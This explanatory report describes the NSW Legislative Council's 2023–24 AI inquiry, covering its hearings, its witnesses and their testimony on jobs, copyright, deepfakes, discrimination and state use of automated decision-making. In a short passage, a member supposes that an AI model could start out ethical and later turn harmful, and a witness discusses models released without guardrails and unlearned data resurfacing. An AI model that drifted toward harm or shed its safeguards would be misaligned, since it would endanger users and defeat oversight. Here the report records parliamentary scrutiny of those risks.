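# Public hearings and witness evidence in the NSW Legislative Council inquiry into artificial intelligence

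## How the inquiry took evidence and who appeared

Between June 2023 and July 2024, Portfolio Committee No. 1 (Premier and Finance) of the New South Wales Legislative Council, the state's upper house, inquired into artificial intelligence (AI) and what the state should do about it. The committee collected written submissions, questioned more than 40 witnesses at public hearings on 8 and 11 March 2024, and tabled its report on 25 July 2024. The report made 12 recommendations, according to NSW Parliament's media release, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024).

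The inquiry began about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the best-known example of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). InnovationAus' *NSW Parliament launches inquiry into AI* reported that the inquiry had broad support from all sides of state politics and was Australia's second parliamentary inquiry into AI in five weeks, after a federal one on generative AI in education.

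### The committee, its powers and its brief

An upper house committee can call witnesses, question them on oath, publish what they say and report to the House. Its report can recommend changes to law or policy, but only Parliament can pass a bill, and ministers can reject any recommendation. The report's influence therefore depends on how persuasive it is and how hard members are willing to push for it afterwards.

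Eight members took part. Jeremy Buckingham of the Legalise Cannabis Party was chair and Robert Borsak of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party was deputy chair. Sarah Kaine, Stephen Lawrence and Cameron Murphy represented Labor, which governed the state, and Jacqui Munro and Chris Rath represented the Liberals. Abigail Boyd of the Greens was a "participating member", who could question witnesses but not vote. Labor held three of the seven full places, so it could not settle the report alone. Murphy and Munro joined as substitutes for Bob Nanva and Damien Tudehope in August and September 2023.

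The committee referred the subject to itself on 27 June 2023, according to the published terms of reference, NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). InnovationAus, however, reported that Parliament approved the inquiry on a Wednesday, the day after that referral.

Those terms run to 14 paragraphs and leave out very little. They cover:

- the extent and impact of AI in the state, with separate paragraphs on social inclusion, customer service, and human rights and democracy
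- the labour market, under six heads from earnings and job security to future skills
- whether existing state and federal laws, on privacy, discrimination, copyright and much else, are fit for purpose
- the NSW Government's own AI policies
- what other jurisdictions have done, and what the state should do next

No paragraph specifically covers catastrophic or extinction risk, so witnesses who wanted to raise it had to rely on the general wording about "risks and challenges".

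Before any public hearing, the committee had a private briefing on 7 September 2023 from Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, and Ian Oppermann, the NSW Government's former chief data scientist. Oppermann returned to testify in March but Walsh did not, so the hearing record contains no evidence from one of the country's best-known AI researchers. Members made site visits on 16 October. The inquiry received 50 submissions and one supplementary submission.

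NSW Parliament's media release *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024) then announced the committee's "first two hearings", which turned out to be its only two. The release said the public gallery would be open and the hearings would be livestreamed.

### How testimony works

Buckingham opened each day by warning witnesses that parliamentary privilege protects them from being sued for defamation over what they say in the hearing, but not if they repeat it outside, for example to a journalist. The warning appears at the start of the transcript for 8 March (NSW Parliament, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, 2024). Buckingham also reminded everyone of the Council's procedural fairness rules.

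Each witness swears an oath or makes an affirmation, the non-religious equivalent with the same legal effect. The transcript for the second day, NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024), lists 26 witnesses, five sworn and 21 affirmed. Witnesses may then make an opening statement, though many decline. The members then ask questions, and the government side went first at the start of both days.

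Unlike in court, no barrister cross-examines witnesses at these hearings, and they can offer opinion, hearsay and figures from memory. Answering on the spot, Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO, the national science agency, put Australia's research and development spending at about 1.6 per cent of national output, against roughly 2.4 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He asked members to forgive any errors. Figures given this way are only as accurate as the witness's memory, so they need checking before anyone relies on them, even when given under oath.

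Witnesses who cannot answer a question at a hearing can take it "on notice" and reply in writing afterwards. Brett McGrath, president of the Law Society of NSW, did this when he could only partly recall a court ruling on a driver's liability in an automated car. He thought the country was Turkey but did not want to give false evidence. The NSW Ombudsman, Paul Miller, took on notice a question about whether any superior court had yet considered procedural fairness and AI. Members can also send supplementary questions after the hearing. Some of the most useful material is therefore in the written answers rather than the transcript.

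Both transcripts are stamped "corrected", but this applies only to the record of what witnesses said, not to whether it was true. For example, the transcript still has Benjamin Kremer of the NSW Bar Association tentatively crediting the line about knowing something when you see it to "Justice Blackman", although it came from Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court. When a witness body wants to change the substance of its evidence, it writes to the committee, and the transcript keeps the original words with a footnote pointing to the letter. The Department of Customer Service, which runs digital policy for the state government, has four such footnotes to a letter received on 10 April 2024. Its officials' evidence on the timing of a new AI policy, and on which projects it covers, is best read with that letter. The NSW Productivity Commission also corrected part of its evidence.

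Stephen Blanks of the NSW Council for Civil Liberties corrected his evidence during the session. Boyd asked whether police should stop using facial recognition until somebody had tested it for bias, and Blanks doubted that this was practical. A few minutes later he remembered that his organisation had called for a moratorium, and told the committee to take that as his answer.

Witnesses had little time to give evidence. NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024), the schedule for the Friday hearing, allotted five hours and 45 minutes to 20 witnesses. The Monday hearing allotted the same time to 26. This averages 15 minutes per witness, including questions, but the time was divided unevenly. The two CSIRO scientists shared 45 minutes, while six academics working on law, policy and economics shared an hour. Buckingham closed the academics' session by saying the committee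 had more questions than before.

### Who appeared

The table sorts the witnesses by kind. An asterisk marks a body with no submission number on the schedules.

| Kind | Friday 8 March 2024 | Monday 11 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and academia | CSIRO Data61 (Hajkowicz, Tyler); ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino); Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (Derbyshire, Oppermann) | University of Sydney (Bridgeman, Liu); Human Technology Institute* (Santow, Farthing); UNSW (Bennett Moses, Manwaring); RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub (Lane, Potts) |
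| Industry | Tech Council of Australia (Rice, Ly); Business Council of Australia (Black, Louie); NSW Farmers (Cooper, Roles); Australian Industry Group* (L. McGrath); Interactive Games and Entertainment Association (Curry, Hoang) | None |
| Creators | Australian Copyright Council (Camilleri); APRA AMCOS, the music rights body (Pickard); Australian Writers' Guild (Pullen) | None |
| Teachers | None | NSW Teachers Federation (Flohm) |
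| Legal profession | None | NSW Bar Association (Kremer); Law Society of NSW (B. McGrath, Ganopolsky) |
| Rights bodies | None | NSW Council for Civil Liberties* (Blanks); Australian Human Rights Commission* (Finlay) |
| Government and regulators | NSW Productivity Commission (Achterstraat); NSW Treasury (Costa) | Independent Commission Against Corruption (Lakatos, Rangott); Ombudsman (Miller, Clayton); Information and Privacy Commission (McCallum, Minutillo); Department of Customer Service (Christie, Roelink, Ho); Department of Education (Graham); NSW Health (Bolevich, Levesque) |

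The order of appearance affected which witnesses had to answer criticism from others. Business groups and creators spoke on the Friday, before the committee had heard from the lawyers, rights bodies or regulators, and the business groups were never asked to respond to those witnesses' criticism. The departments appeared last, at 3.45 on the Monday afternoon, so members could put the earlier criticism directly to them. Munro asked them about the Ombudsman's doubts over how well agencies had taken up the AI Assurance Framework, the government's mandatory self-assessment for its AI projects.

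The categories also overlap more than a table shows. Edward Santow is listed under academia, but he told the inquiry that he sat on the AI Review Committee, the expert panel that advises on the government's larger or riskier AI projects. The Ombudsman had hired researchers from the automated decision-making centre to map how state agencies and councils use such systems, and two people from the centre had given evidence on the Friday. When the Ombudsman and the centre agree about what agencies are doing, they are partly relying on the same research.

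That research reached Parliament on Friday 8 March, the day of the first hearing. It was probably the most important new evidence available to the inquiry, but members had only a weekend to read it before questioning its sponsor. By Monday afternoon Boyd had skimmed it and Buckingham had not finished it. Some officials were also new to their subject. Rachel McCallum had been Information Commissioner for a week. Laura Christie of the Department of Customer Service had only recently taken over the AI Assurance Framework and could not say what the review panel had considered before then.

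According to the submission numbers on the two schedules (Monday's is NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024)), 21 of the 50 submissions came from organisations or people who also gave oral evidence. The committee received the other 29 only in writing, so members could not question the people behind them. Four organisations testified without a numbered submission.

When a witness had also made a submission, the submission usually has more detail. Kremer summarised the Bar Association's proposed ban on "manipulative" AI in a few words, and Buckingham objected that advertising and politics are manipulative too. Kremer then had to read out the drafted wording, which is much narrower. The oral evidence was more up to date. McGrath conceded that developments overseas had made the submissions "outdated to a degree", and used his opening statement to report what the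 European Union and Britain had done since.

### Who was missing

Two of the witnesses represented workers. Claire Pullen spoke for the Australian Writers' Guild and Amber Flohm for the NSW Teachers Federation, a union with more than 60,000 members in public education. Nobody appeared for Unions NSW, the peak body for the state's unions, or for nurses, public servants, or retail or transport workers. Five industry organisations sent nine people. The witness list was lopsided for an inquiry with six separate questions about the labour market.

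No frontier AI developer appeared in its own name on either day, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. The closest substitute was the Tech Council of Australia, which speaks for technology companies in general. Hajkowicz told the committee that Australia was becoming a "downstream user" of AI built elsewhere, which makes their absence more awkward, since the people who knew most about the systems under discussion were overseas. When Jason Potts of RMIT said that "the builders of the model don't know why it did the thing", Santow disagreed with part of what followed, but no developer was there to settle the matter. Paul Lakatos, a commissioner of the state's anti-corruption body, discussed how ChatGPT fills in false details and said he had never used it.

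The committee also did not call anyone whose main concern is catastrophic risk, although at least one such group had made a submission. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian organisation that works on long-term risks, recommended treating the dangers of AI as a high priority. On its page about the submission, *NSW AI Inquiry*, it also worried that the prospect of economic growth could impair a government's judgement about regulation. On the Friday morning, Boyd asked Hajkowicz about extinction. Hajkowicz thought the risk was low, and no witness with the opposite view was on the list.

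People subject to automated decisions were not directly represented either. The witness lists include no consumer, disability or Aboriginal organisations, although the terms of reference specifically mention disadvantaged people. No local councils appeared.

Of the bodies that did not appear that Monday, the NSW Police Force was probably the one the committee most needed to hear from. Boyd asked four panels about police use of facial recognition. Kremer did not know enough about how police were using it. Miller pointed out that oversight of police had moved from the Ombudsman to another body. Christie, the last to be asked, replied, "I can't talk to the specifics of that example."

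## Testimony on jobs, creative work and safety

### The economic forecasts

The business case for AI at the hearings relied on a few large estimates, which members had little chance to test. Ben Rice of the Tech Council of Australia, which represents about 160 technology companies, told the committee that generative AI could be worth between $45 billion and $115 billion a year to Australia by 2030. The range comes from scenarios of slow, medium and fast adoption. The gain would come partly from higher productivity in existing industries and partly from new AI products and companies.

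Abigail Boyd of the Greens asked whether the figure meant GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Rice, a lawyer, said "I believe so" and offered to confirm it. He also had to get back to her on whether anyone had peer-reviewed the work. When Boyd asked for other studies that gave a number, Rice named none, according to NSW Parliament's transcript.

Australia's GDP was about $2.6 trillion at the time, so the forecast amounts to roughly 2 to 4 per cent of GDP. That isn't outlandish, but the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. The difference depends on how fast businesses adopt the technology, which Rice said would depend a lot on regulation. The forecast is therefore also an argument about regulation, made by a body whose members would have to comply with the rules.

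In the next session, Wendy Black of the Business Council of Australia, which represents about 130 of the country's largest companies, said generative AI could add "from $115 billion a year". If she was using the same study as the Tech Council, she presented its best-case figure as a minimum. Black also cited a 2019 estimate of almost $600 billion a year for AI in general, which is nearly a quarter of 2024 GDP. No member asked about either figure.

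Peter Achterstraat, the NSW Productivity Commissioner, told the hearing that full adoption of the technologies over about ten years could improve the state's output "by up to 3 per cent". In a letter dated 25 March 2024, Achterstraat and Costa (2024) corrected this to lifting growth "to 3 per cent a year for over 10 years". They also added "a year" to a similar statement by Matthew Costa, a director at NSW Treasury.

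Under the original wording, the economy ends up 3 per cent bigger than it would have been, but under the corrected wording it grows by 3 per cent every year, which makes it about 34 per cent bigger after ten years. Some of that growth would have happened without the technologies. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, for example, the extra output after ten years would be about 10 per cent. The letter from Achterstraat and Costa doesn't give a baseline growth rate, so readers can't work out from it how much the technologies add.

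Costa said that the modelling behind the 3 per cent figure covered a range of technologies, not only AI, and that he and his colleagues had compared the result with the computing boom of the 1990s. The modelling also left out the cost of copyright disputes. When Labor's Cameron Murphy raised the prospect of lawsuits against AI users in five years' time, Achterstraat agreed that it was a huge issue and said the commission had not covered it.

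### Jobs and wages

Nobody gave the committee an estimate of how many jobs AI would eliminate. Labor's Stephen Lawrence asked Rice for one, and Rice said the Tech Council was still researching the question. Rice thought AI was better at helping people do their jobs than at replacing them completely, and gave the example of a call centre, where it could find answers faster than a human operator.

Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO was more willing than the business groups to say who might lose work to AI. He thought what Uber did to taxis could happen to knowledge work, and that fashion photographers had reason to worry. When Lawrence asked whether AI could wipe out a graphic design firm of two or three people, Hajkowicz called that plausible, but said such a firm might also use AI to win clients overseas.

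Achterstraat said there was little historical evidence of wholesale job losses from new technology, and he drew on his own career to reassure the inquiry. As a young accountant in the 1970s, he was by his account good at adding up and not much else. Then the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 arrived, and he expected to lose his job. Instead, he and his colleagues moved on to analysing the numbers, which he found more rewarding.

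This is one man's experience, and he went on to become Productivity Commissioner. He also told the committee that nobody had planned the retraining: "It just sort of happened and I was fortunate." His experience is therefore a weak basis for expecting the same to happen to people in other jobs.

Black relied on the paint company Dulux in much the same way, bringing it up in four answers. She said Dulux had automated a process without anyone losing their job, and that its workers now had better, higher-paid jobs. This shows that automation and higher pay can go together at one company, which Boyd hadn't denied. Boyd asked whether the law should require businesses to raise wages when automation raises their profits. Black replied that a productive, profitable business was the only way to lift wages, and pointed to the Productivity Commission's work. Boyd countered that supermarket wages had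 stayed flat as automation increased, and argued that capital had taken a growing share of productivity gains over 20 years. Black doubted her data, but neither had figures with them, so the transcript doesn't settle the argument.

Labor's Sarah Kaine asked about the quality of the new jobs. The commission had called in its submission for a "careful balance" between protecting workers and allowing innovation, and Kaine asked who would decide what was balanced. Achterstraat said he preferred to talk about "worker opportunity", meaning retraining. Kaine said disruption had so far tended to move people from secure jobs into less secure ones, and asked whether he expected the market to fix this.

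Achterstraat, the witness with the strongest official interest in productivity, then made concessions that undercut his optimistic opening account. He said there would "undoubtedly possibly be market failure", in which employers would not retrain the people they displaced, and that governments would have to provide training and some kind of safety net. He added that some people might need other government support.

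Adrian Roles of NSW Farmers, an enthusiast who has used digital tools on his family's farm for over 20 years, said the technology would favour people who already farm well and make bad decisions worse.

On the Monday, Amber Flohm of the NSW Teachers Federation spoke mostly about control and workload, according to NSW Parliament's transcript. She said early results from a research project with the University of Sydney showed that teachers were worried about losing their professional independence. They also had no spare time to learn new tools. She was happy for AI to mark multiple-choice tests, from which teachers learn nothing, but wanted teachers to decide how and when to use it in class.

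### Copyright and creative work

The creators' panel made the more immediate complaint that AI companies had already taken their work. Eileen Camilleri of the Australian Copyright Council set out the legal argument.

1. **The right.** A copyright owner controls several acts, including copying a work and transmitting it online. Anyone else needs permission unless an exception applies.
2. **The input.** Uploading a book, script or song to train a model makes a copy. In Camilleri's view this is enough, whether or not the finished model stores the work in any ordinary sense and whether or not its answers resemble it. She had not seen a case that she would comfortably call fair dealing, the set of exceptions for purposes such as reporting news.
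3. **The output.** If the result reproduces a substantial part of an existing work, it may also infringe. The user can be liable for that without owning any copyright in the result, because Australian law requires a human author. A very elaborate prompt might one day count as enough human effort.

Lawrence pressed Camilleri on the input, suggesting that it resembled putting a book in a library. Camilleri answered that donating a book copies nothing, while photocopying it and donating the photocopy does. The distinction is sound and her legal opinion was strong, but no Australian court had yet confirmed it. She conceded that there had been no litigation on AI, only older cases about material such as phone books.

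Copyright is hard to enforce when AI developers are overseas. Claire Pullen of the Australian Writers' Guild knew that her members' plays were in Books3, a collection of texts that developers have used to train AI. She asked how she could sue a company based in America with its money in one country and its headquarters in another. Nicholas Pickard of APRA AMCOS, the music rights body, wanted developers to disclose what they had copied, whether they had permission and where the copying took place.

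Pullen called training "theft". Pickard cited OpenAI's statement to a British parliamentary inquiry that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. OpenAI thereby acknowledged that the companies need the material, but did not concede that using it is illegal. The creators had some support from employers. Louise McGrath of the Australian Industry Group said that if stealing copyright was not permitted with a pencil, it shouldn't be permitted with AI.

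Pullen said some writers would accept a licence fee, but others would refuse to let a model absorb a style they had spent a career developing. She compared asking for a television series about dancing in Sydney with asking for a *Strictly Ballroom* series, which relies on a particular director's look. Creators also have moral rights, which protect their connection to a work even after they sell the copyright. These include the right to object if somebody falsely attributes the work.

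Copyright is even less suited to Indigenous cultural knowledge. A community may hold a story or a traditional medicine collectively, with no individual author, and the material is often far too old for protection. Camilleri gave the limit as 70 years, though for most works it is 70 years after the author's death. She said payment alone would not be enough for this material, and suggested that the state write best-practice guidelines while the federal government considered a separate law. Pullen wanted penalties for feeding First Nations stories into AI models at all, and said fake Aboriginal art made with AI was already circulating.

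Pickard cited research by the French and German music rights societies, SACEM and GEMA, and said that in a worst case AI would cut the music industry's revenue by 27 per cent within four years. In his next sentence he spoke of a hit of over a quarter, without repeating that this was the worst case. The study, which the two societies published in January 2024, estimated that 27 per cent of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. The estimate covers songwriters' and composers' income in France and Germany. It doesn't cover Australia or the revenue of the wider industry, including concerts and record labels.

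Pullen had no comparable figure, but she explained how AI could harm writers. A television writer starts by taking notes in the writers' room, moves on to scene breakdowns, then co-writes a scene, then an episode, and may eventually run a series. If AI takes the notes, new writers lose that first job. She did not object to using AI for budgeting or scheduling, which some of her members were keen to hand over.

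Pullen's most practical proposal was to attach conditions to arts funding. Much of the state's screen production depends on a grant or rebate, so the government could require applicants to promise that they had not used generative AI, and demand the money back if they had. This would need no change to copyright law, which is federal. But a flat ban would also cover the budgeting and scheduling uses she had just welcomed, and someone would have to check that applicants complied. Pullen described a producer who received $15,000 to pay a First Nations writer, never paid the writer, closed the company, started another and went on getting grants. The funding agency had told her that the contract was in order when it assessed the application.

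Murphy asked whether anyone could undo past copying. Camilleri, borrowing a comparison from another inquiry, said nobody can take an ingredient out of a baked cake. Pullen disagreed, saying "if it got in, it can get out."

Paul Tyler, who leads a data privacy team at CSIRO, had already explained that morning why it is so hard to remove information from a trained model. A model stores what it learned as a vast set of numbers, and no one can identify which ones correspond to a particular work or person. Researchers have tried to make large models forget, but a model appears to have forgotten only until "someone does something tricky with it" and the information comes back. Tyler said the problem had no real technical solution at that point.

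Tyler was answering a question about privacy, but the same difficulty applies to a play. Pullen is partly right, because a developer can delete the play from its collection and train a new model. But retraining is expensive and does not remove copies of the old model that other people already have. The practical dispute is over who should pay, and Pullen said the companies should have thought about that before they started.

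The third of the committee's 12 recommendations concerns copyright, but the state can only press the federal government to act. The federal government has since sided with creators on the main point. In October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy works to train AI without permission or payment. She left licensing and cheaper ways to enforce copyright to an expert reference group. Camilleri had told the committee about the group after it first met in February 2024.

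### Fakes and misinformation

Hajkowicz's main safety worry for 2024 and 2025 was a system as capable as ChatGPT "but without guardrails", the restrictions that stop a model from helping with dangerous or illegal requests. Someone could release one for free, which would leave no seller to regulate. He also expected more impersonation, both of individuals and on a mass scale, possibly by foreign governments. He cautioned members that cybersecurity was not his strongest subject.

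He said of fakes, "A lot of what is gen AI created we cannot detect." He suggested watermarks, which identify an image or video as AI-generated and were voluntary at the time. If a watermark were compulsory, anyone who left it off would be breaking the rule. But that wouldn't help viewers recognise fakes made by people willing to do so, so he also wanted public education and better detection tools.

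On the Monday, Jason Potts of RMIT was confident that better detection would solve the problem. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, replied that he didn't see how anyone could promise the good side would win the race. Hajkowicz's evidence supports Santow, at least for 2024.

Murphy was concerned that courts generally accept a business record as true unless someone shows otherwise, and asked whether they should now verify such records first. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, was reluctant to change the rule, because a party can already challenge a doubtful record and a court can examine it more closely when more is at stake. Lewis Rangott, head of corruption prevention at the Independent Commission Against Corruption, said the commission had not yet found a deepfake in its evidence. It did see plenty of fake invoices, CVs and emails, and he expected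 AI to make such fakes more convincing.

Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, called misinformation a serious and growing problem but warned that attempts to suppress it could censor opinions. She said there was no agreed definition of misinformation anywhere in the world, and she did not want to leave it to Google to decide what counts. She put more weight on teaching people to judge what they see, with separate approaches for children and for communities with less access to technology.

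Stephen Blanks of the NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted people to be able to take legal action themselves. Australians can already sue a business for misleading conduct without waiting for a regulator, and he thought the law worked because of this. The federal government's proposed misinformation law gave powers only to agencies, which he called a fundamental defect. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024.

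### Discrimination and human rights

Finlay supported remedies for individuals but thought Blanks's approach put too much on them. People whom an algorithm has treated unfairly often can't see how it works, or even that it was involved. The bias may have entered during training, long before they applied for anything. She wanted developers and users to consider human rights from the design stage onwards. Her objection is strong, because a right to sue is of little use to people who don't know they have been wronged.

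Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW, gave the committee an example from hiring. The law forbids an employer to reject someone because of race, but a recommendation system that never considers race can still favour CVs with features that happen to exclude a racial group. She argued that the rule should stay the same but that Parliament would have to word it differently to cover such cases. The state was reviewing its Anti-Discrimination Act at the same time, but the review's terms of reference did not include machine learning.

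More broadly, Blanks wanted a human rights Act, which Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory already had but New South Wales did not. The Law Society of NSW also supported one. As Blanks described it, such an Act would govern how state agencies behave, so it would have much less effect on a private company's chatbot or hiring software. He wanted private companies to have a legal duty to use AI in ways that are "fair and reasonable".

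He argued that consent could not serve this purpose, since people tick the box because they need the service. Boyd cited a transport inquiry where the official answer to concerns about facial recognition on buses was that passengers who objected could stay off the bus. Finlay said people must have a realistic way to use essential services without the technology. Blanks also complained that NSW privacy law capped compensation at $40,000, a figure he said had not changed for decades. The two witnesses agreed that police should pause their use of facial recognition.

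### Energy and extinction

Boyd asked Hajkowicz whether anyone had modelled AI's effect on the electricity network. He didn't know of any modelling, and guessed that air conditioning would matter more. He expected AI's demand for electricity to be significant but did not know how large it would be. Neither he nor Tyler knew of any other country that regulated this demand. Hajkowicz thought that users should at least insist on knowing the carbon emissions from building a model. No later witness on the Friday filled this gap in the evidence, which was notable because other witnesses valued AI at over $100 billion a year.

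Boyd last asked Hajkowicz for his "p(doom)", slang among AI researchers for a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. Hajkowicz hadn't heard the term. He put AI very low on the list of things that might wipe people out, and said that much of the media coverage had no basis in anything observable. When Boyd asked again for a number, Hajkowicz would only say "somewhere at the lower end of the scale".

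His main reason was that "Humans are still way more risky than AI." He was treating the two as separate dangers, although earlier in the session he had described people misusing AI that had no guardrails. He also did not explain how a disaster might happen or what evidence would change his mind, and Boyd had no time left to ask.

The exchange takes up roughly 230 words of NSW Parliament's transcript, or less than two minutes of speech. It was the only discussion of extinction on the Friday. On the Monday, the academics and lawyers came closest to the subject when they talked about control. Bennett Moses wanted a human to be accountable for any decision by a weapon to kill, and Brett McGrath of the Law Society mentioned that California was considering "kill switches" for AI. When Murphy worried that a model might start out ethical and later become harmful, Benjamin Kremer of the Bar Association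 called it "a Skynet problem", after the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films, and went back to explaining how to draft a definition.

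## Testimony on the government's own use of AI

### What agencies disclosed

When the inquiry began, no NSW agency or council had a specific duty to report its use of automated decision-making (ADM), in which a computer system makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. The Ombudsman's research was the first attempt to map ADM use across the state. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey of public servants, searches of websites, annual reports and procurement records, and five case studies based on interviews. The Ombudsman did not use his powers to compel answers.

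| Survey to October 2023 | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 206 | 128 |
| Responded | 77 | 35 |
| Reported using or planning ADM | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |
| Planned, in development or in pilot | About a third | 23 |

The researchers included any system that contributed to a decision affecting people, whether or not it used AI. They excluded clinical decisions and let agencies define what counted as one system, so they called the result a mapping rather than a count. Some officials resisted the researchers' term for these systems and preferred "workflow systems".

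Kimberlee Weatherall told the committee that every portfolio used automation and that simpler forms were more common than AI. Some of the simpler systems are used for important decisions. Corrective Services reported using a partly automated decision tree to classify prisoners and planned to add predictive analytics. Another system registers births without human involvement. A journalist used it to register the name "Methamphetamine Rules", although the law prohibits offensive names.

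iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* repeated the researchers' estimate that state agencies' systems would increase by 50 per cent in three years. The arithmetic is simple: if a third of the systems are still to come, they equal half of those already running. But Weatherall and colleagues called this a potential increase, because some new systems will replace old ones. They also thought that officials filling in a survey would remember new projects first.

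The bigger weakness is that agencies chose what to disclose. Nearly two-thirds of the state bodies and almost three-quarters of councils didn't respond. The three rural councils that answered reported no systems, but the document search found possible systems in every type of council, including rural ones. The survey total was 213. The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM Systems* (2024), which accompanied the research, added later information from agencies and had 275 entries, almost 30 per cent more. The count of 275 comes from the Ombudsman's submission to a federal inquiry, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*.

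Paul Miller, the Ombudsman, drew a stronger conclusion from the research than it supports. Cyber Daily quoted him as saying that less than half of the systems reported to the researchers had any legal input at the design stage. That finding comes from only 26 follow-up surveys, and the researchers warned that the dataset was small. Miller had better grounds for saying that his office did not know how each system was designed, legally validated or tested.

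### The AI Assurance Framework

The state's main safeguard was the AI Assurance Framework, which became mandatory for agencies in March 2022. Ian Oppermann led its development as chief data scientist. His evidence in NSW Parliament's transcript describes roughly this process:

1. The agency starts with what the system will produce, such as an insight, an alert or a decision, and considers whom it could harm.
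2. It works backwards to the algorithm and the data, checking for poor data quality and for minority groups that the data leaves out.
3. It puts the parts back together and decides how far officials should rely on the output. Some systems should only offer an insight for a person to consider carefully.
4. It sends the project to the AI Review Committee if the project costs $5 million or more, if the Digital Restart Fund (a state fund for digital projects) pays for it, or if the self-assessment shows high risk.
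5. The committee works with the agency to reduce the risk or limit how the agency uses the system.

Oppermann also had a quick way to find the source of a worry about a project, which was to take out the AI and, if the worry remained, take out the data too. If the worry was still there, the problem was what the agency was trying to do.

The committee had reviewed projects from Health, Police, Education and Justice, including the education department's generative AI. The government abolished Oppermann's post at the end of 2023, and he told the inquiry he was "no longer sure" whether the committee was operating. NSW Health had decided to write its own variation of the framework. Oppermann thought the state had lost a small expert group that could handle complex cases, but that agencies would eventually have to build the skill themselves because a central office could never review everything.

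Edward Santow still described himself as a member of the committee three days later, so it had at least not been dissolved. Laura Christie of the Department of Customer Service then said the department intended to build the framework into its checks on technology projects costing $5 million or more. The department's written corrections, which NSW Parliament published, clarified that the framework also covers cheaper projects and systems already in operation. They also moved the expected release of the updated framework from late 2024 to mid-2024.

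The corrections don't quite match Oppermann's account. The department says a project goes through the general technology checks because of its size or because it receives Digital Restart Fund money. It goes to the AI Review Committee if its risk is still mid-range or higher after the agency has tried to reduce it. This is a lower threshold than Oppermann's "high levels of risk", but the agency rates the risk itself. An agency that underestimates the risk of its own system can therefore keep it from the committee, whose members are the people most likely to notice the mistake.

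Santow thought agencies needed stronger incentives and more capability to apply the framework conscientiously. The research gives his concern some support, since respondents to the 26 follow-up surveys reported that only four systems had been through the framework. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the framework was new, some of the systems may not have used AI, and councils don't have to follow it.

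Generative AI created a further problem. Oppermann said that he and his colleagues had designed the framework assuming that agencies would adopt AI through deliberate projects. Now an ordinary software upgrade could add AI to a tool that staff already used. The department answered that the framework covers existing systems, which formally covers these upgrades, but someone in the agency still has to notice the upgrade and start an assessment.

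### What a human in the loop needs

Agencies often answer worries about automation by pointing to a human in the loop, a person who checks the output before it takes effect. Oppermann called a person who approves everything only "a rubber stamp". His first example of human review was the state's mobile phone detection cameras. An algorithm examines a picture of a driver holding something and judges whether it is a phone or something else, such as a chocolate bar. A person then checks the picture and can reject that judgement before anyone is fined. This works only if the reviewer has enough time, training and confidence to overrule the algorithm.

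Transport for NSW gave the researchers a similar account of human review. The review protects drivers from false positives, in which the algorithm flags an offence that didn't happen. If reviewers see only flagged pictures, they can do little about false negatives, the phones that the algorithm misses. That balance is probably right for traffic fines, since most people would rather let a guilty driver go than fine an innocent one.

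Oppermann's second example was an algorithm that monitors emergency patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A false negative may kill someone, while a false positive costs money and takes staff away from other patients. He compared the algorithm with the existing practice of nurses checking vital signs on periodic rounds. If neither of the algorithm's error rates is higher than that of the rounds, constant monitoring is arguably an improvement, provided that staff know the algorithm's limits and can overrule it.

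Oppermann's comparison doesn't settle whether a hospital should use an algorithm that does better on one kind of error and worse on the other. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. The rounds catch 14 of them and raise 30 false alarms, while the algorithm catches 18 and raises 90. The algorithm finds four more people who might have died, but it sends staff to 60 more patients who don't have sepsis, and staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

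Labor's Stephen Lawrence doubted that better accuracy was enough. He worried that officials would defer to software just as juries tend to treat some scientific evidence as infallible. Oppermann agreed, saying that people either ignore an alert or assume it is always right.

### Robodebt and the data behind a decision

Witnesses repeatedly raised robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Somebody who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were unemployed and had correctly reported no income. The government left the person to disprove the debt. In a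 2019 court case, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis.

Weatherall said people had not received clear explanations of how the government calculated their debts. She thought a person challenging a decision often doesn't need the algorithm and may only need to know which data the agency used and where it came from. Abigail Boyd of the Greens suggested a notice listing the data used to calculate the debt, and Weatherall agreed.

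This is a sensible, inexpensive rule for data-matching errors, but a list of data wouldn't always be enough. Under Robodebt, the annual income figure could be accurate while the averaging was wrong, so the notice would also have to show the calculation, as Weatherall's suggested wording did.

Santow argued that where the law already gives people a right to reasons for a decision, the agency should also have to explain it meaningfully in plain English, since source code would be useless to most people. But generative AI can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its decision, so he argued that in some cases an expert should be able to check the explanation against the system.

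Robodebt also shows a gap in the state's framework. Lyria Bennett Moses of UNSW pointed out that the scheme wasn't AI, and that defenders of the federal AI ethics principles had given this as the reason the principles didn't cover it. The department said the NSW framework applies to systems "containing AI components", so it probably wouldn't cover a state version of robodebt that used only simple arithmetic.

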